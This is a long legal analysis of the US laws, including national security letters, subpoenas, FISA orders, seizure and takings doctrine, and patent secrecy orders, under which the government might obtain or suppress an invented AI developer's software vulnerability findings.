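A national security letter usually comes with a gag order. The FBI imposes it by certifying that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life or safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The certifying official must be at least a Deputy Assistant Director at headquarters or the head of a field office. The recipient may tell its lawyers and any staff whose help it needs to comply, but the gag order then binds them too.

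The ban covers the fact that the FBI "has sought or obtained access to information or records". It does not cover what the recipient already knew, so after receiving a letter the company could still report a flaw to a maintainer, as long as it did not mention the letter.

Section 2709 sets no end date for a gag. Since 2015 the law has required the Attorney General to have procedures for reviewing gags periodically. Under those procedures the FBI reconsiders a gag three years after it opens a full investigation and again when it closes the investigation. If the FBI decides at closing that the gag should continue, the procedures require no further review. Google publishes the national security letters it is now free to show, with two dates for each. One entry lists November 2012 and May 2024, which suggests a gag of more than eleven years, while another lists October 2023 and May 2024.

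A recipient can challenge the request, the gag or both under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*. A court can set aside the request if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". The recipient can contest the gag simply by notifying the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court for a nondisclosure order. The gag remains in force during the case.

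A recipient can easily challenge a gag order, but winning is hard because the judge must issue the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. If the government asks, the judge must also review its submissions without showing them to the recipient. A recipient that ignores a letter risks contempt once a court has ordered it to comply. Knowingly violating a gag order to obstruct an investigation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

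### How the courts shaped the gag

The early letters had none of these safeguards. In *Doe v. Ashcroft* (2004), the head of a small internet company challenged a letter that forbade him to tell anybody about it. The statute did not mention lawyers or courts. Judge Victor Marrero in New York held that the letter violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures, because a recipient would reasonably conclude that he had to comply without going to a judge. He also held that a permanent gag that could not be challenged violated the First Amendment. Congress responded in 2006, while the case was on appeal, by adding judicial review and relaxing the gag (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters*, 2024).

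Under the 2006 version of the law, a recipient had to sue to challenge the gag, and if a senior official certified the danger, the judge had to accept the certification unless it was made in bad faith. In *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found both features unconstitutional. It kept the rest of the law by reading it narrowly, so that the harm had to relate to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation and the government had to go to court to justify the gag if a recipient objected. The judges did not regard the gag as ordinary censorship, because the recipient had learned the secret only through its dealings with the government.

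In 2013 a federal judge in California, who was not bound by that reading, refused to adopt it and barred the FBI from issuing letters under section 2709 at all. She put her order on hold during the appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2014). A review group appointed by President Obama recommended that a judge approve every letter before the FBI sent it, but Congress did not require this. In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 it adopted much of the Second Circuit's procedure, including the 30-day deadline, and required the periodic reviews. It also let companies publish the number of letters they receive in broad bands, such as 0 to 499.

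The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the new law in *In re National Security Letter* (2017) against a challenge by CREDO Mobile, a phone company, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The judges applied strict scrutiny, the toughest test for limits on speech, because the gag bans speech on one particular subject. They found that the law passed because the government has a compelling interest in keeping its investigations secret, an official must justify each gag individually, and a recipient can have a judge review it. The judges acknowledged that a gag might outlast its investigation but thought that review by the FBI and the courts was a sufficient safeguard.

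*Twitter v. Garland* (2023) was about the bands. Twitter wanted to publish the exact number of letters and surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013, and the FBI said the numbers were classified. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny and, after reading classified evidence, ruled for the government. It accepted that exact numbers could show adversaries which services the government was watching. It also held that the government did not have to go to court before imposing the restriction, partly because Twitter had learned the information only from the government's confidential demands. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

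These rulings help the government hide a demand, but they would be much less useful for hiding a vulnerability. In each case judges accepted secrecy for something the company had learned from the government, whereas the company in the hypothetical case found the flaws without the government's help. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), holding that Florida could not permanently forbid a grand jury witness to repeat his own testimony. The Court stressed that the witness, a reporter, had the information before he testified.

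### Tools that can reach documents

The other tools can reach the contents of files. They differ mainly in what has to exist before an agency can use them.

| Tool | What the government needs first | Who decides | Does holding findings meet that test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | A federal criminal investigation | A prosecutor, then a judge if the recipient objects | No, but a bystander with relevant records must comply |
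| Search warrant | Probable cause that a place contains evidence of a crime | A judge | No, but a bystander's files can contain evidence |
| Intelligence surveillance or search order | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | The intelligence court | No |
| Business-records order, older investigations | Relevance to a foreign-intelligence or counterterrorism investigation | The intelligence court | No, but the company need not be the target |
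| Business-records order, newer investigations | Facts tying the person in the records to a foreign power | The intelligence court | No, and the company is the wrong kind of business |
| Section 702 directive | A foreign target abroad | Officials choose targets under rules the court approves each year | No |

### Grand jury subpoenas

Federal prosecutors use grand juries, which are panels of citizens, to investigate crimes. A grand jury subpoena can demand documents from anyone without probable cause. A judge may quash a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive, but the Supreme Court made relevance objections very hard to win in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991). The recipient must show that there is no reasonable possibility that the category of documents will produce anything relevant to the investigation.

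This is probably the government's most practical route to individual findings. If criminals broke into a hospital through one of the 400 flaws the company has not reported, prosecutors would want to know whether the criminals found the flaw themselves or stole the company's record of it. A subpoena for that record, any exploit, and the log of who opened the file would clearly seek relevant evidence. A subpoena for the other 999 records would be much harder to justify. The Court wrote in *R. Enterprises* that grand juries "are not licensed to engage in arbitrary fishing expeditions".

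A public ledger like Anthropic's could help a prosecutor slightly. The prosecutor could cite an entry's hash to identify exactly one record, which would answer any complaint that the demand was vague, but would still need some other reason to think the record mattered.

A subpoena can obtain only what the recipient has kept. Signal, the messaging service, received a grand jury subpoena in October 2026 and could provide only the dates when an account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A company could delete its exploits once engineers have confirmed and fixed the flaws. The deletion would have to be routine, because destroying files to keep them out of a federal investigation is a serious crime.

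Federal rules impose secrecy on grand jurors, prosecutors and court staff but generally not on witnesses, so the company could tell the maintainers, its customers or the press that it had received a subpoena. Courts can order banks and communication providers not to alert the customer whose records the government wants, but such an order wouldn't apply to a subpoena for the company's own files.

The company may worry more about what happens to the files afterwards. Since 2001 the federal rules have let prosecutors share grand jury material with intelligence officials if it involves foreign intelligence, which includes information on the country's ability to protect itself against attack or sabotage by a foreign power. Information about a flaw in power-grid software could fall into that category. Prosecutors are not allowed to use a grand jury as a cover for collecting intelligence, but an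 intelligence agency may end up with a copy of an exploit they obtain in a real case.

Congress has written one subpoena power specifically about vulnerabilities, in the defense authorization law for 2021. It lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal civilian cyber agency, obtain from an internet provider the name and contact details of the owner of a vulnerable system the agency has spotted online, so that it can warn the owner. The agency must already know about the flaw, so the power does not help it learn about new ones.

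### Search warrants

A warrant is faster and more intrusive than a subpoena, since agents can copy the files on the day they arrive. They must first show a judge probable cause to believe the place holds evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may take. The owner of the place does not have to be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a police search for photographs of a violent protest at a student newspaper whose staff were not suspects.

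Congress responded with the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally bars searches for unpublished material that somebody intends to publish in a newspaper, book, broadcast or similar form. A researcher who plans to publish an account of a flaw after the patch has a reasonable claim to that protection. The company's claim is weaker, because most of its files are technical records it would never publish in that form. The Act also has exceptions, including for suspects and for seizures needed to prevent death or serious injury. Even where the Act applies, the government usually just has to use a subpoena instead.

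If the company stores its findings with a cloud provider, the government might not need to approach the company. The Congressional Research Service (2011) lists warrants and grand jury or trial subpoenas among the ways to obtain a customer's records from a provider. Prosecutors would normally get a warrant for the contents of the company's files. A court can order the provider not to tell the company. Since 2017, Justice Department policy has generally limited these gag orders to a year, and department guidance has told prosecutors to ask a business for its own data first unless this would harm the investigation. Neither is a law, so the department could change them. A holder that wants to be sure of hearing about a demand could keep the only decryption keys itself.

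### Intelligence orders, and which of them are in force

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) created a separate court that meets in secret and normally hears only from the government. To get an ordinary surveillance or search order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the government filed 254 final applications for such orders in 2025. A US company does not meet that test just by holding findings, nor does an engineer just by having a foreign passport. If the FBI had good evidence that one of the 30 foreign engineers was working for an intelligence service, it could monitor that person's accounts and collect any findings that passed through them.

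The business-records power would suit an agency better, but most of it has expired. According to ODNI, the broad version let the FBI obtain "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. Since March 15, 2020, the FBI has been able to use that version only for investigations that began before that date or offenses that began or occurred before it. For everything newer, the law has reverted to its 1998 form, which requires specific facts linking the person in the records to a foreign power and covers only transport carriers, hotels and similar lodging, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental companies. A software developer is none of these, and it would be hard to argue that its servers are a physical storage facility.

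The exception for old investigations matters because the FBI has tracked some foreign hacking groups for well over six years. If agents on such a case thought that a group was using one of the company's unreported flaws, the broad version would let them ask the court to order the company to hand over its record of that flaw, with a separate gag order. They would have to identify what they wanted by a person, account, address, device or similarly specific term, which would make it hard to demand every finding a company has. A single order can still bring in a lot of data. The court approved only three of these orders in 2025, and they produced 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers.

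Congress has fought more over Section 702 of FISA, which let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US providers without an individual order for each target. ODNI counted 349,823 targets in 2025. The provision expired on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court authorizations remain valid until their own end dates. The court last approved the program in March 2026, and the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

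Providers therefore still have to comply. In June, some lawmakers worried that companies would go to court and stop handing over data in the meantime, though people on all sides expected such challenges to fail (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). The intelligence court rejected a similar argument in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired. Members of both parties want to revive section 702, possibly through the annual defense bill, but negotiators had not settled that by mid-November. If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target once the current authorization ends.

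An agency could not use section 702 to demand the company's files, because the targets must be foreigners abroad. It could collect the chats of a foreign customer who was already a legitimate target, including any flaws the model had found for that customer. It might also collect the company's report to a maintainer abroad who was a target. Agencies may not choose a foreign target in order to spy on a particular person in the United States, so they couldn't target maintainers to read the company's reports.

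### The Fourth Amendment and a company's own files

The Fourth Amendment gives customers little protection against national security letters. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no constitutional privacy interest in the records their bank keeps about them or the numbers they dial through a phone company. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to extend that reasoning to long-term records of a phone's location, but it did not overrule the earlier cases.

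A finding is different because it is the company's own work. Businesses have Fourth Amendment rights in their papers, so agents normally need a warrant to search the company's servers without its consent. But the Court has been much more lenient when the government instead orders the company to find and hand over the documents itself. Since *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), it has generally required only that the agency have authority to investigate, that the demand be reasonably specific, and that the documents be relevant. The company must also be able to object before it faces a penalty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because the law gave hotel owners no such chance.

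A company that wants to resist should therefore spend little time arguing that its findings are private and instead ask what the agency is investigating and why all 1,000 records are relevant. A general wish to learn what the company knows is not an investigation. If the agency can identify a real one, the Fourth Amendment will probably only narrow the demand. The amendment also does little to limit how the government uses records it has lawfully obtained.

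### How far the agency would get

The agency probably could not use any of these tools to get a copy of all 1,000 records. After a real attack, though, prosecutors could get the records connected to it, along with any relevant exploits. The company should read the subpoena closely, offer the relevant records first, and ask the judge to limit who sees the exploits and how the government stores them.

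None of these tools would stop the company from reporting the other flaws. An FBI agent might ask it to delay telling a maintainer while agents watched an intruder, and the company might well agree, but it could refuse. It would have to weigh the request against the risk to everyone else using the software. These powers also don't let an agency bar foreign staff from the files. A gag might keep most of them from learning that the FBI had sent a letter, but they could keep working with the findings.

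The agency would have the most room for creative legal arguments if it demanded new work from the company. Subpoenas cover existing documents, so a recipient doesn't have to run its model to create more. But a FISA surveillance order can direct a communications carrier, landlord or "other specified person" to provide the technical assistance needed to carry it out. An agency with a valid order against a foreign spy could argue that the company must help it break into the spy's phone, using an exploit the company already has or one its model could find.

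The ordinary wiretap law has a similar provision, which the Ninth Circuit interpreted in *Company v. United States* (2003). The FBI wanted to listen to conversations in a car through its built-in emergency assistance system. The judges thought a company could be made to help only if it provided a service to the target and was uniquely placed to assist. They still ruled against the FBI, because the eavesdropping stopped the system from working for the customer. On that reading, an AI developer with no connection to the spy would not have to help. It is less clear whether the developer would have to help if the spy is one of its customers, but selling access to a model doesn't uniquely place a company to break into a customer's phone.

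## Seizing findings, and what compensation would be owed

If an agency has no investigation to justify a subpoena, no current US law clearly allows it to take a domestic company's findings and pay for them. Title II of the Defense Production Act used to let the President requisition goods for defense. In 1953 Congress renewed only three of the Act's seven titles and let Title II expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Title II covered equipment, supplies, materials and facilities, so the government would probably have struggled to use it to take knowledge.

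### The seizure powers that remain

Some older laws let the President seize a factory whose owner refuses a government order. One of them, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* (50 U.S.C. 3816), dates from 1948 and can be used in peacetime. The President may order "articles or materials" from anyone who runs a plant, mine or other facility able to produce them, provided Congress has authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. If the owner refuses, the President can take immediate possession of the facility and run it to produce the order. The government owes a fair price for the goods and rent for the plant. Willful refusal is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the Defense Production Act.

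A military agency could order the 1,000 records as "articles" and threaten to seize the company's offices. An exploit that a military hacking unit is ready to use might count as an article, but a written description of a flaw is harder to fit into that category. The seizure power is also meant for taking over production. Officials who seized the offices could try to run the model to find more flaws, but the law doesn't make the engineers who know how to run it stay. If the company rents its computing from a cloud provider, it also has very little plant to seize.

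*Industrial mobilization* (10 U.S.C. 4882) is similar but applies only in wartime or when war is imminent. It covers plants that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", which might include exploits. The section doesn't define war, and a President who had sent troops into an undeclared conflict would probably claim it applied. A third law in the U.S. Code, *Procurement of Ships and Material During War*, concerns factories equipped to build ships or war material for the Navy.

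Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) also lets the President close or take control of wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or threat of war. He can do the same to radio stations in other national emergencies. The owners are entitled to just compensation. These powers cover the means of sending messages, so control of a company's internet connection would not entitle officials to read the files on its servers.

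Presidents impose most sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. Once the President has declared an emergency over a foreign threat, he can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Blocking freezes the property without transferring ownership. Since 2001 he has also been able to confiscate property, but only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack, and only from foreign persons, organizations or countries that he determines were involved. The invented company is American. The government might argue that its foreign investors have an interest in its files, but they own shares in the company, not the files themselves. A US office of a foreign security firm would be more exposed to these powers.

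### Truman and the steel mills

Without a statute, the government would have to rely on the President's own constitutional powers, as President Truman did when he seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the steel companies and their workers could not agree on a new contract, a federal wage board failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman believed that a stoppage would endanger national defense. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of the mills, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, but Congress took no action.

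The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge blocked the seizure on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. On June 2, 55 days after Truman's order, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. The owners got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the President to take property: the requisition title that expired the following year, and the 1948 plant-seizure law that is still in force. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either, and called the requisition procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labor disputes. Black held that the President could not use his command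 of the armed forces to take private property and keep production going, because that was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

Judges now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on the majority opinion. Jackson argued that the extent of the President's power depends on the position Congress has taken, and he sorted cases into three categories.

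| What Congress has done | The President's power, in Jackson's view | A seizure order for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the act, expressly or by implication | At its greatest, and courts strongly presume the act is valid | Fits only if a finding is an "article" under a plant-seizure law and the President follows that law's steps |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" where much depends on events | The government's likely argument, since no seizure law mentions findings |
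| Expressed or implied a will that the act contradicts | At its lowest, with only the President's own powers, minus those Congress has over the subject | The more likely result |

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had already set procedures for such situations and Truman had used none of them. The same reasoning applies fairly well to findings. Congress has authorized rated orders, information demands, plant seizures after a refused order, and confiscation of some foreign property, but it let the general requisition power lapse in 1953. The government could reasonably answer that letting a law expire is not the same as forbidding something, and that Congress was not thinking about software at the time. A judge who upheld the seizure would still have to explain why the President may skip every procedure Congress enacted.

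Government lawyers would probably also argue that an exploit for use on a foreign network falls within the President's military role. Jackson was willing to give the President wide latitude when he turned the armed forces "against the outside world". But he also wrote that the military may not seize property without legal support just because the property is important or even essential to the armed forces. The government would be taking the exploit from an American company, even though the target would be abroad.

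The government had also cited President Roosevelt's seizure of an aircraft plant in 1941. Jackson rejected the comparison, partly because that company had binding contracts to supply the government. The invented company has no such contracts, so it is in a stronger position than an AI developer that already works for the Pentagon.

### Why a copy is different from a mill

When the Court ruled, the steel companies got back everything that Sawyer had taken. Copying a company's findings would not interrupt its work even for a day, but a court could not undo the copying. If a ruling took 55 days, as it did in the steel case, the agency might already have used several of the exploits. A company that expects a seizure therefore needs a court order before the copying starts, or within hours.

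The government might also argue that it has taken nothing, because the company still has its files. The Supreme Court largely answered this argument in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Companies that wanted to sell pesticides had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data, which had cost Monsanto more than $23.6 million to produce. Congress let the agency use one company's data to assess a rival's application and publish some of the data. The Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment if state law treats them as property. It also held that, because a trade secret's value lies in exclusive access, the owner loses that property once others may use the secret, even if the information remains useful to the owner.

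Monsanto still lost on much of its data. The Court found a possible taking only for trade secrets submitted between October 1972 and September 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. Before that there was no such guarantee, and afterwards companies had notice from the law of how the agency could use their data.

The invented company has a decent claim that its 400 unreported findings are trade secrets. The definition in *Monsanto* covers a compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't have it, and doesn't require the information to be about the holder's own product. The company would have to show that it uses the findings in its business, for example to improve a scanning service, and a plan to give them all away would weaken its claim. Its claim to the 600 reported findings is weaker, because telling a secret to people with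 no duty to keep it ends the property right, and most maintainers have never promised the finder confidentiality.

*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) also helps the company, because the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it takes, just as it must for land. A federal program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, 47 percent of it in one year. The Hornes refused, and the government fined them the market value of the raisins plus a penalty. The Court distinguished *Monsanto*, holding that selling raisins is not a government benefit that officials can make conditional on giving some up. Officials would therefore have trouble arguing that a company must hand over findings in exchange for being allowed to sell AI models. The Court also let the Hornes raise the takings argument as a defense against the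 fine, without first paying it and then suing.

Neither case involved knowledge that the government took and kept secret. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting in part in *Monsanto*, thought that public disclosure did more harm than use inside an agency. If an intelligence agency copied the findings and told no competitor, it could argue that the company's competitive advantage was intact. The company would reply that it had lost the right to decide who uses its secrets, and that a target may discover an exploit the agency uses against it.

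Few other rulings address the question. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, found only one case in which a court struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets. The statute was a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients, and the two judges in the majority disagreed about why it should be struck down. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block a California law requiring AI developers to publish general information about their training data, because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any trade secret. xAI has appealed.

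### Suing for money afterwards

The Fifth Amendment doesn't require the government to pay before it takes property. Under *Monsanto*, if a law authorizes the taking and the owner can sue for compensation later, a court won't stop it. The owner sues in the Court of Federal Claims under the Tucker Act. In *Youngstown*, the government argued that the companies could claim money later, but the Court doubted that owners could recover for a seizure no law allowed. It also thought the damage would be hard to measure.

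The company should therefore begin by arguing that no law authorizes the seizure. If it wins that argument, it can ask for an injunction. Otherwise, it will probably have only a claim for money.

The government might try to avoid paying by citing an emergency, which Musser lists among the exceptions that could let regulators escape takings claims. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government owed oil companies nothing for depots in Manila that the US Army destroyed as Japanese forces approached. But the Army had paid for the fuel it used, and an agency that seized exploits in order to use them would be closer to that situation.

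### What the findings are worth

In *Horne* the Court repeated the usual rule that compensation is the property's market value at the time of the taking. There is a market for vulnerabilities. Some software makers pay rewards for reports, and The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes a "grey market" in which governments buy or license exploits from private brokers. The National Security Agency budgeted $25.1 million for buying vulnerabilities in the 2013 fiscal year, enough by one estimate for at least 100 to 625 of them, or at most about $40,000 to $250,000 each. Suppose that all 25 of the company's exploits are for flaws it hasn't reported.

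| Part of the company's stock | Who might pay | Likely compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 unreported flaws with exploits | Governments and brokers | About $1 million to $6.3 million in total at the 2013 prices, and possibly much less today |
| 375 other unreported flaws | Makers that offer rewards | Modest, since many open-source projects can't pay |
| 600 reported flaws | Almost nobody who could buy them lawfully | Close to nothing |

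The government would argue that even these figures are too high. A rival with a similar model could search the same code, so a buyer shouldn't pay much more than the cost of another search. The government could also point out that the company had planned to report the flaws to maintainers for free. The company could reply that market value depends on what a willing buyer would pay, whatever the owner had planned. But in *United States v. Cors* (1949), a case about a tugboat requisitioned in the Second World War, the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for a price increase that its own demand had caused. Governments are the main lawful buyers of exploits, so applying that rule here could remove much of the flaws' market value.

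The price also depends on how long a flaw is likely to stay unpatched. Suppose a buyer would pay $10,000 for each month that an exploit works. If there is a one-in-ten chance each month that the maker patches the flaw, the exploit lasts ten months on average and is worth about $100,000. If several AI developers are searching the same code and the chance rises to one in two, it lasts two months on average and is worth $20,000. Once a patch ships, the value falls quickly. Courts value property as of the day it is taken, so a patch that ships a week later shouldn't reduce the award, though a buyer on that day would already have allowed for the risk of a patch.

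The company's biggest loss may be goodwill, which courts generally leave out of just compensation. Its security business could suffer for years if maintainers stopped trusting it with private reports. If the agency's use of an exploit put other people's systems at risk, those people would have no claim to a share of the award.

### Proposals for public ownership

A government that owned part of an AI developer might not need to seize its findings, because it could change the company's disclosure policy from the inside. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Three days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, and give the public votes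 and board seats. The bill has not become law. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalization would speed up the merging of companies and government, and warned of a Chinese-style "social credit system".

Others want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, would seize the companies and give their owners "$20 and bus fare". That is hard to reconcile with the Fifth Amendment, which would require compensation much closer to market value. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, avoid much of this problem by proposing to turn the companies into public agencies only if they fail financially, when they would be cheap. They argue that public labs would be more open and answer to voters. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial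 Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and argues that people have long made similar demands during technological revolutions.

None of these proposals is mainly about vulnerabilities, but public ownership would settle who decides whether to report a flaw. The staff who report flaws would also work for the same government as the agencies that want to use them, and a government that is open with voters might still not tell maintainers about flaws. The essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* identifies a practical limit, which is that staff carry some know-how only in their heads. This matters little for the 1,000 existing findings, because the company wrote them down so that another engineer could reproduce them, but it matters much more if the government wants new ones, since the engineers could resign.

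## Secrecy orders on patent applications

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid a company from disclosing its own invention, even if the government neither funded it nor owns any part of it. This power applies only once someone files a patent application. Nobody needs a patent to report a software flaw or sell an exploit, so the Act covers almost no vulnerability findings, though it could cover the methods used to produce them.

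### From filing to order

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screens every application on arrival, including provisional ones, which are short early filings that secure a filing date. According to *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's examiners' manual, staff refer anything that might affect national security to the relevant defense agencies. A 2003 executive order made the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the federal civilian cyber agency, a defense agency for this purpose.

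Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if the government has no property interest in an invention, the Commissioner for Patents first decides whether disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security and, if so, lets the agencies inspect the application. If an agency head then concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental", the Commissioner must issue a secrecy order. If the government has a property interest, the agency head need only think that disclosure "might" be detrimental. The Act never defines "detrimental". The Federation of American Scientists, which has tracked the program for years, considers it a lower standard than the "damage" to national security that classification requires.

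The USPTO normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, which gives the agencies plenty of time to review them first. It can issue three types of secrecy order, which vary widely in severity.

| Type | When the USPTO uses it | What the owner may still do | New orders, fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unclassified technology under export control | Share it for legitimate business, with an export license where needed, and seek patents in 18 listed countries | 145 |
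| 2 | Classified or classifiable content, where the owner has a Pentagon security agreement | Share it with cleared people under the rules for classified information | 103 |
| 3 | Everything else | Nothing without permission, though many orders come with a permit that loosens the ban | 108 |

The company in the invented case has no security agreement, so it would probably get a type 3 order if its application contained anything sensitive enough to classify. The USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) describes this type as covering content the government would classify if it had a property interest in the invention.

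A secrecy order covers the application and the invention in any form. The owner may not describe the invention to anyone who did not already know of it, including employees, unless the order allows this. If the owner has already told a US citizen in the United States, it must warn that person about the order and the penalties. If it has told a foreign national or somebody abroad, it must not reveal the order to that person and must send their name and address to the USPTO.

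Willful disclosure carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The USPTO can also declare the invention abandoned, which ends any claim for compensation.

The owner of an invention made in the United States cannot legally avoid secrecy review by filing abroad first, because filing in another country requires a license until six months after the US filing. Anyone who files without one can lose the US patent and, if the breach was willful, faces the same criminal penalties as for violating a secrecy order. The rule covers only patent filings, so it does not stop a company from sending a bug report to a maintainer in Germany. The USPTO also does not show defense agencies applications for inventions made outside the United States, so a method developed in a company's London office would escape their review.

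### What a software company might file

Someone who finds a flaw in another person's program has discovered a fact about that program and has not invented anything. Patents are also too slow to help a company that plans to publish its findings within 90 days, since an application may take years. The 1,000 records in the hypothetical case would therefore stay outside the Invention Secrecy Act unless the company put some of them into a patent application.

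There are three things that it might plausibly try to patent:

- **A method of finding flaws.** A developer could file on the way its model chooses which code to examine, tests a suspected flaw and discards false alarms. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank*, software patents have been harder to get, but the USPTO screens an application whether or not it would ever lead to a patent.
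- **An exploit technique.** A new way of defeating a memory protection that works on many programs is closer to an invention than a single flaw is. Few people would want to patent one, because attackers ignore patents.
- **A mitigation.** Companies do patent defenses. A secrecy order on one would do the most harm, because the owner could not give the defense to the people who need it.

A secrecy order could also cover a developer's actual findings, since it extends to material information relevant to the application. Patent lawyers like worked examples, and a developer might describe some of the 25 exploits to show that its method works. The company can avoid this by using flaws that makers have already patched, or invented ones. If it has already included the exploits, it can ask the agency to lift the order in return for deleting them, provided the application still explains the invention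 without them.

Publishing a method before applying for a patent is the surest protection against a secrecy order. An order to keep a published method secret would be futile, and under USPTO rules, futility is a ground for asking the office to withdraw an order. US law lets inventors file up to a year after their own publication, though most other countries do not.

It is hard to predict which software inventions would attract attention because the agencies' guide for screeners, the Patent Security Category Review List, is mostly secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* has the 1971 edition and a redacted one from 2009. The 1971 list went well beyond weapons and included solar cells more than 20 percent efficient. The Federation noted that the government had not released the criteria in use in 2018. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* names cybersecurity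 and encryption among the technologies that may be subject to orders. That is a sensible guess by a law firm, but it does not confirm what is on the list.

### Davida and Nicolai

The closest precedents involve two inventors who tried to patent encryption devices in the 1970s. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, designed a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle built a cheap voice scrambler for citizens band and marine radios. In April 1978 both received secrecy orders at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), although the government owned neither invention.

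Davida's university protested, the press covered the story, and the government withdrew his order in June, about six weeks after issuing it. Nicolai also went public, and his order lasted until October. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, blamed the Davida order on a mistake within the agency. He said the Nicolai order was a harder decision, because his staff had disagreed and he had sided with those who wanted secrecy.

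Davida and Nicolai won by embarrassing the government, not in court. They could talk about having received the orders because a secrecy order covers the invention and material information about it, whereas the gag on a national security letter covers the demand itself. Both men named the agency and complained openly, and nobody prosecuted them. An AI developer with a secrecy order on its scanning method could probably do the same, as long as it didn't explain the method and didn't mention the order to foreign nationals it had already told about the method.

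The NSA now rarely asks for these orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces USPTO statistics, shows that the NSA sponsored only two new orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, both in 2024. The Navy sponsored 168 that year.

### How many orders there are

The USPTO had 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, more than the 6,149 in effect at the end of 1958, early in the Cold War. Officials call an order a "John Doe" order when the government has no property interest in the invention. These orders are the ones that matter to a company like the one in the invented case.

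| Fiscal year | In effect at year end | New orders | John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,784 | 132 | 39 |
| 2018 | 5,792 | 85 | 43 |
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 18 |

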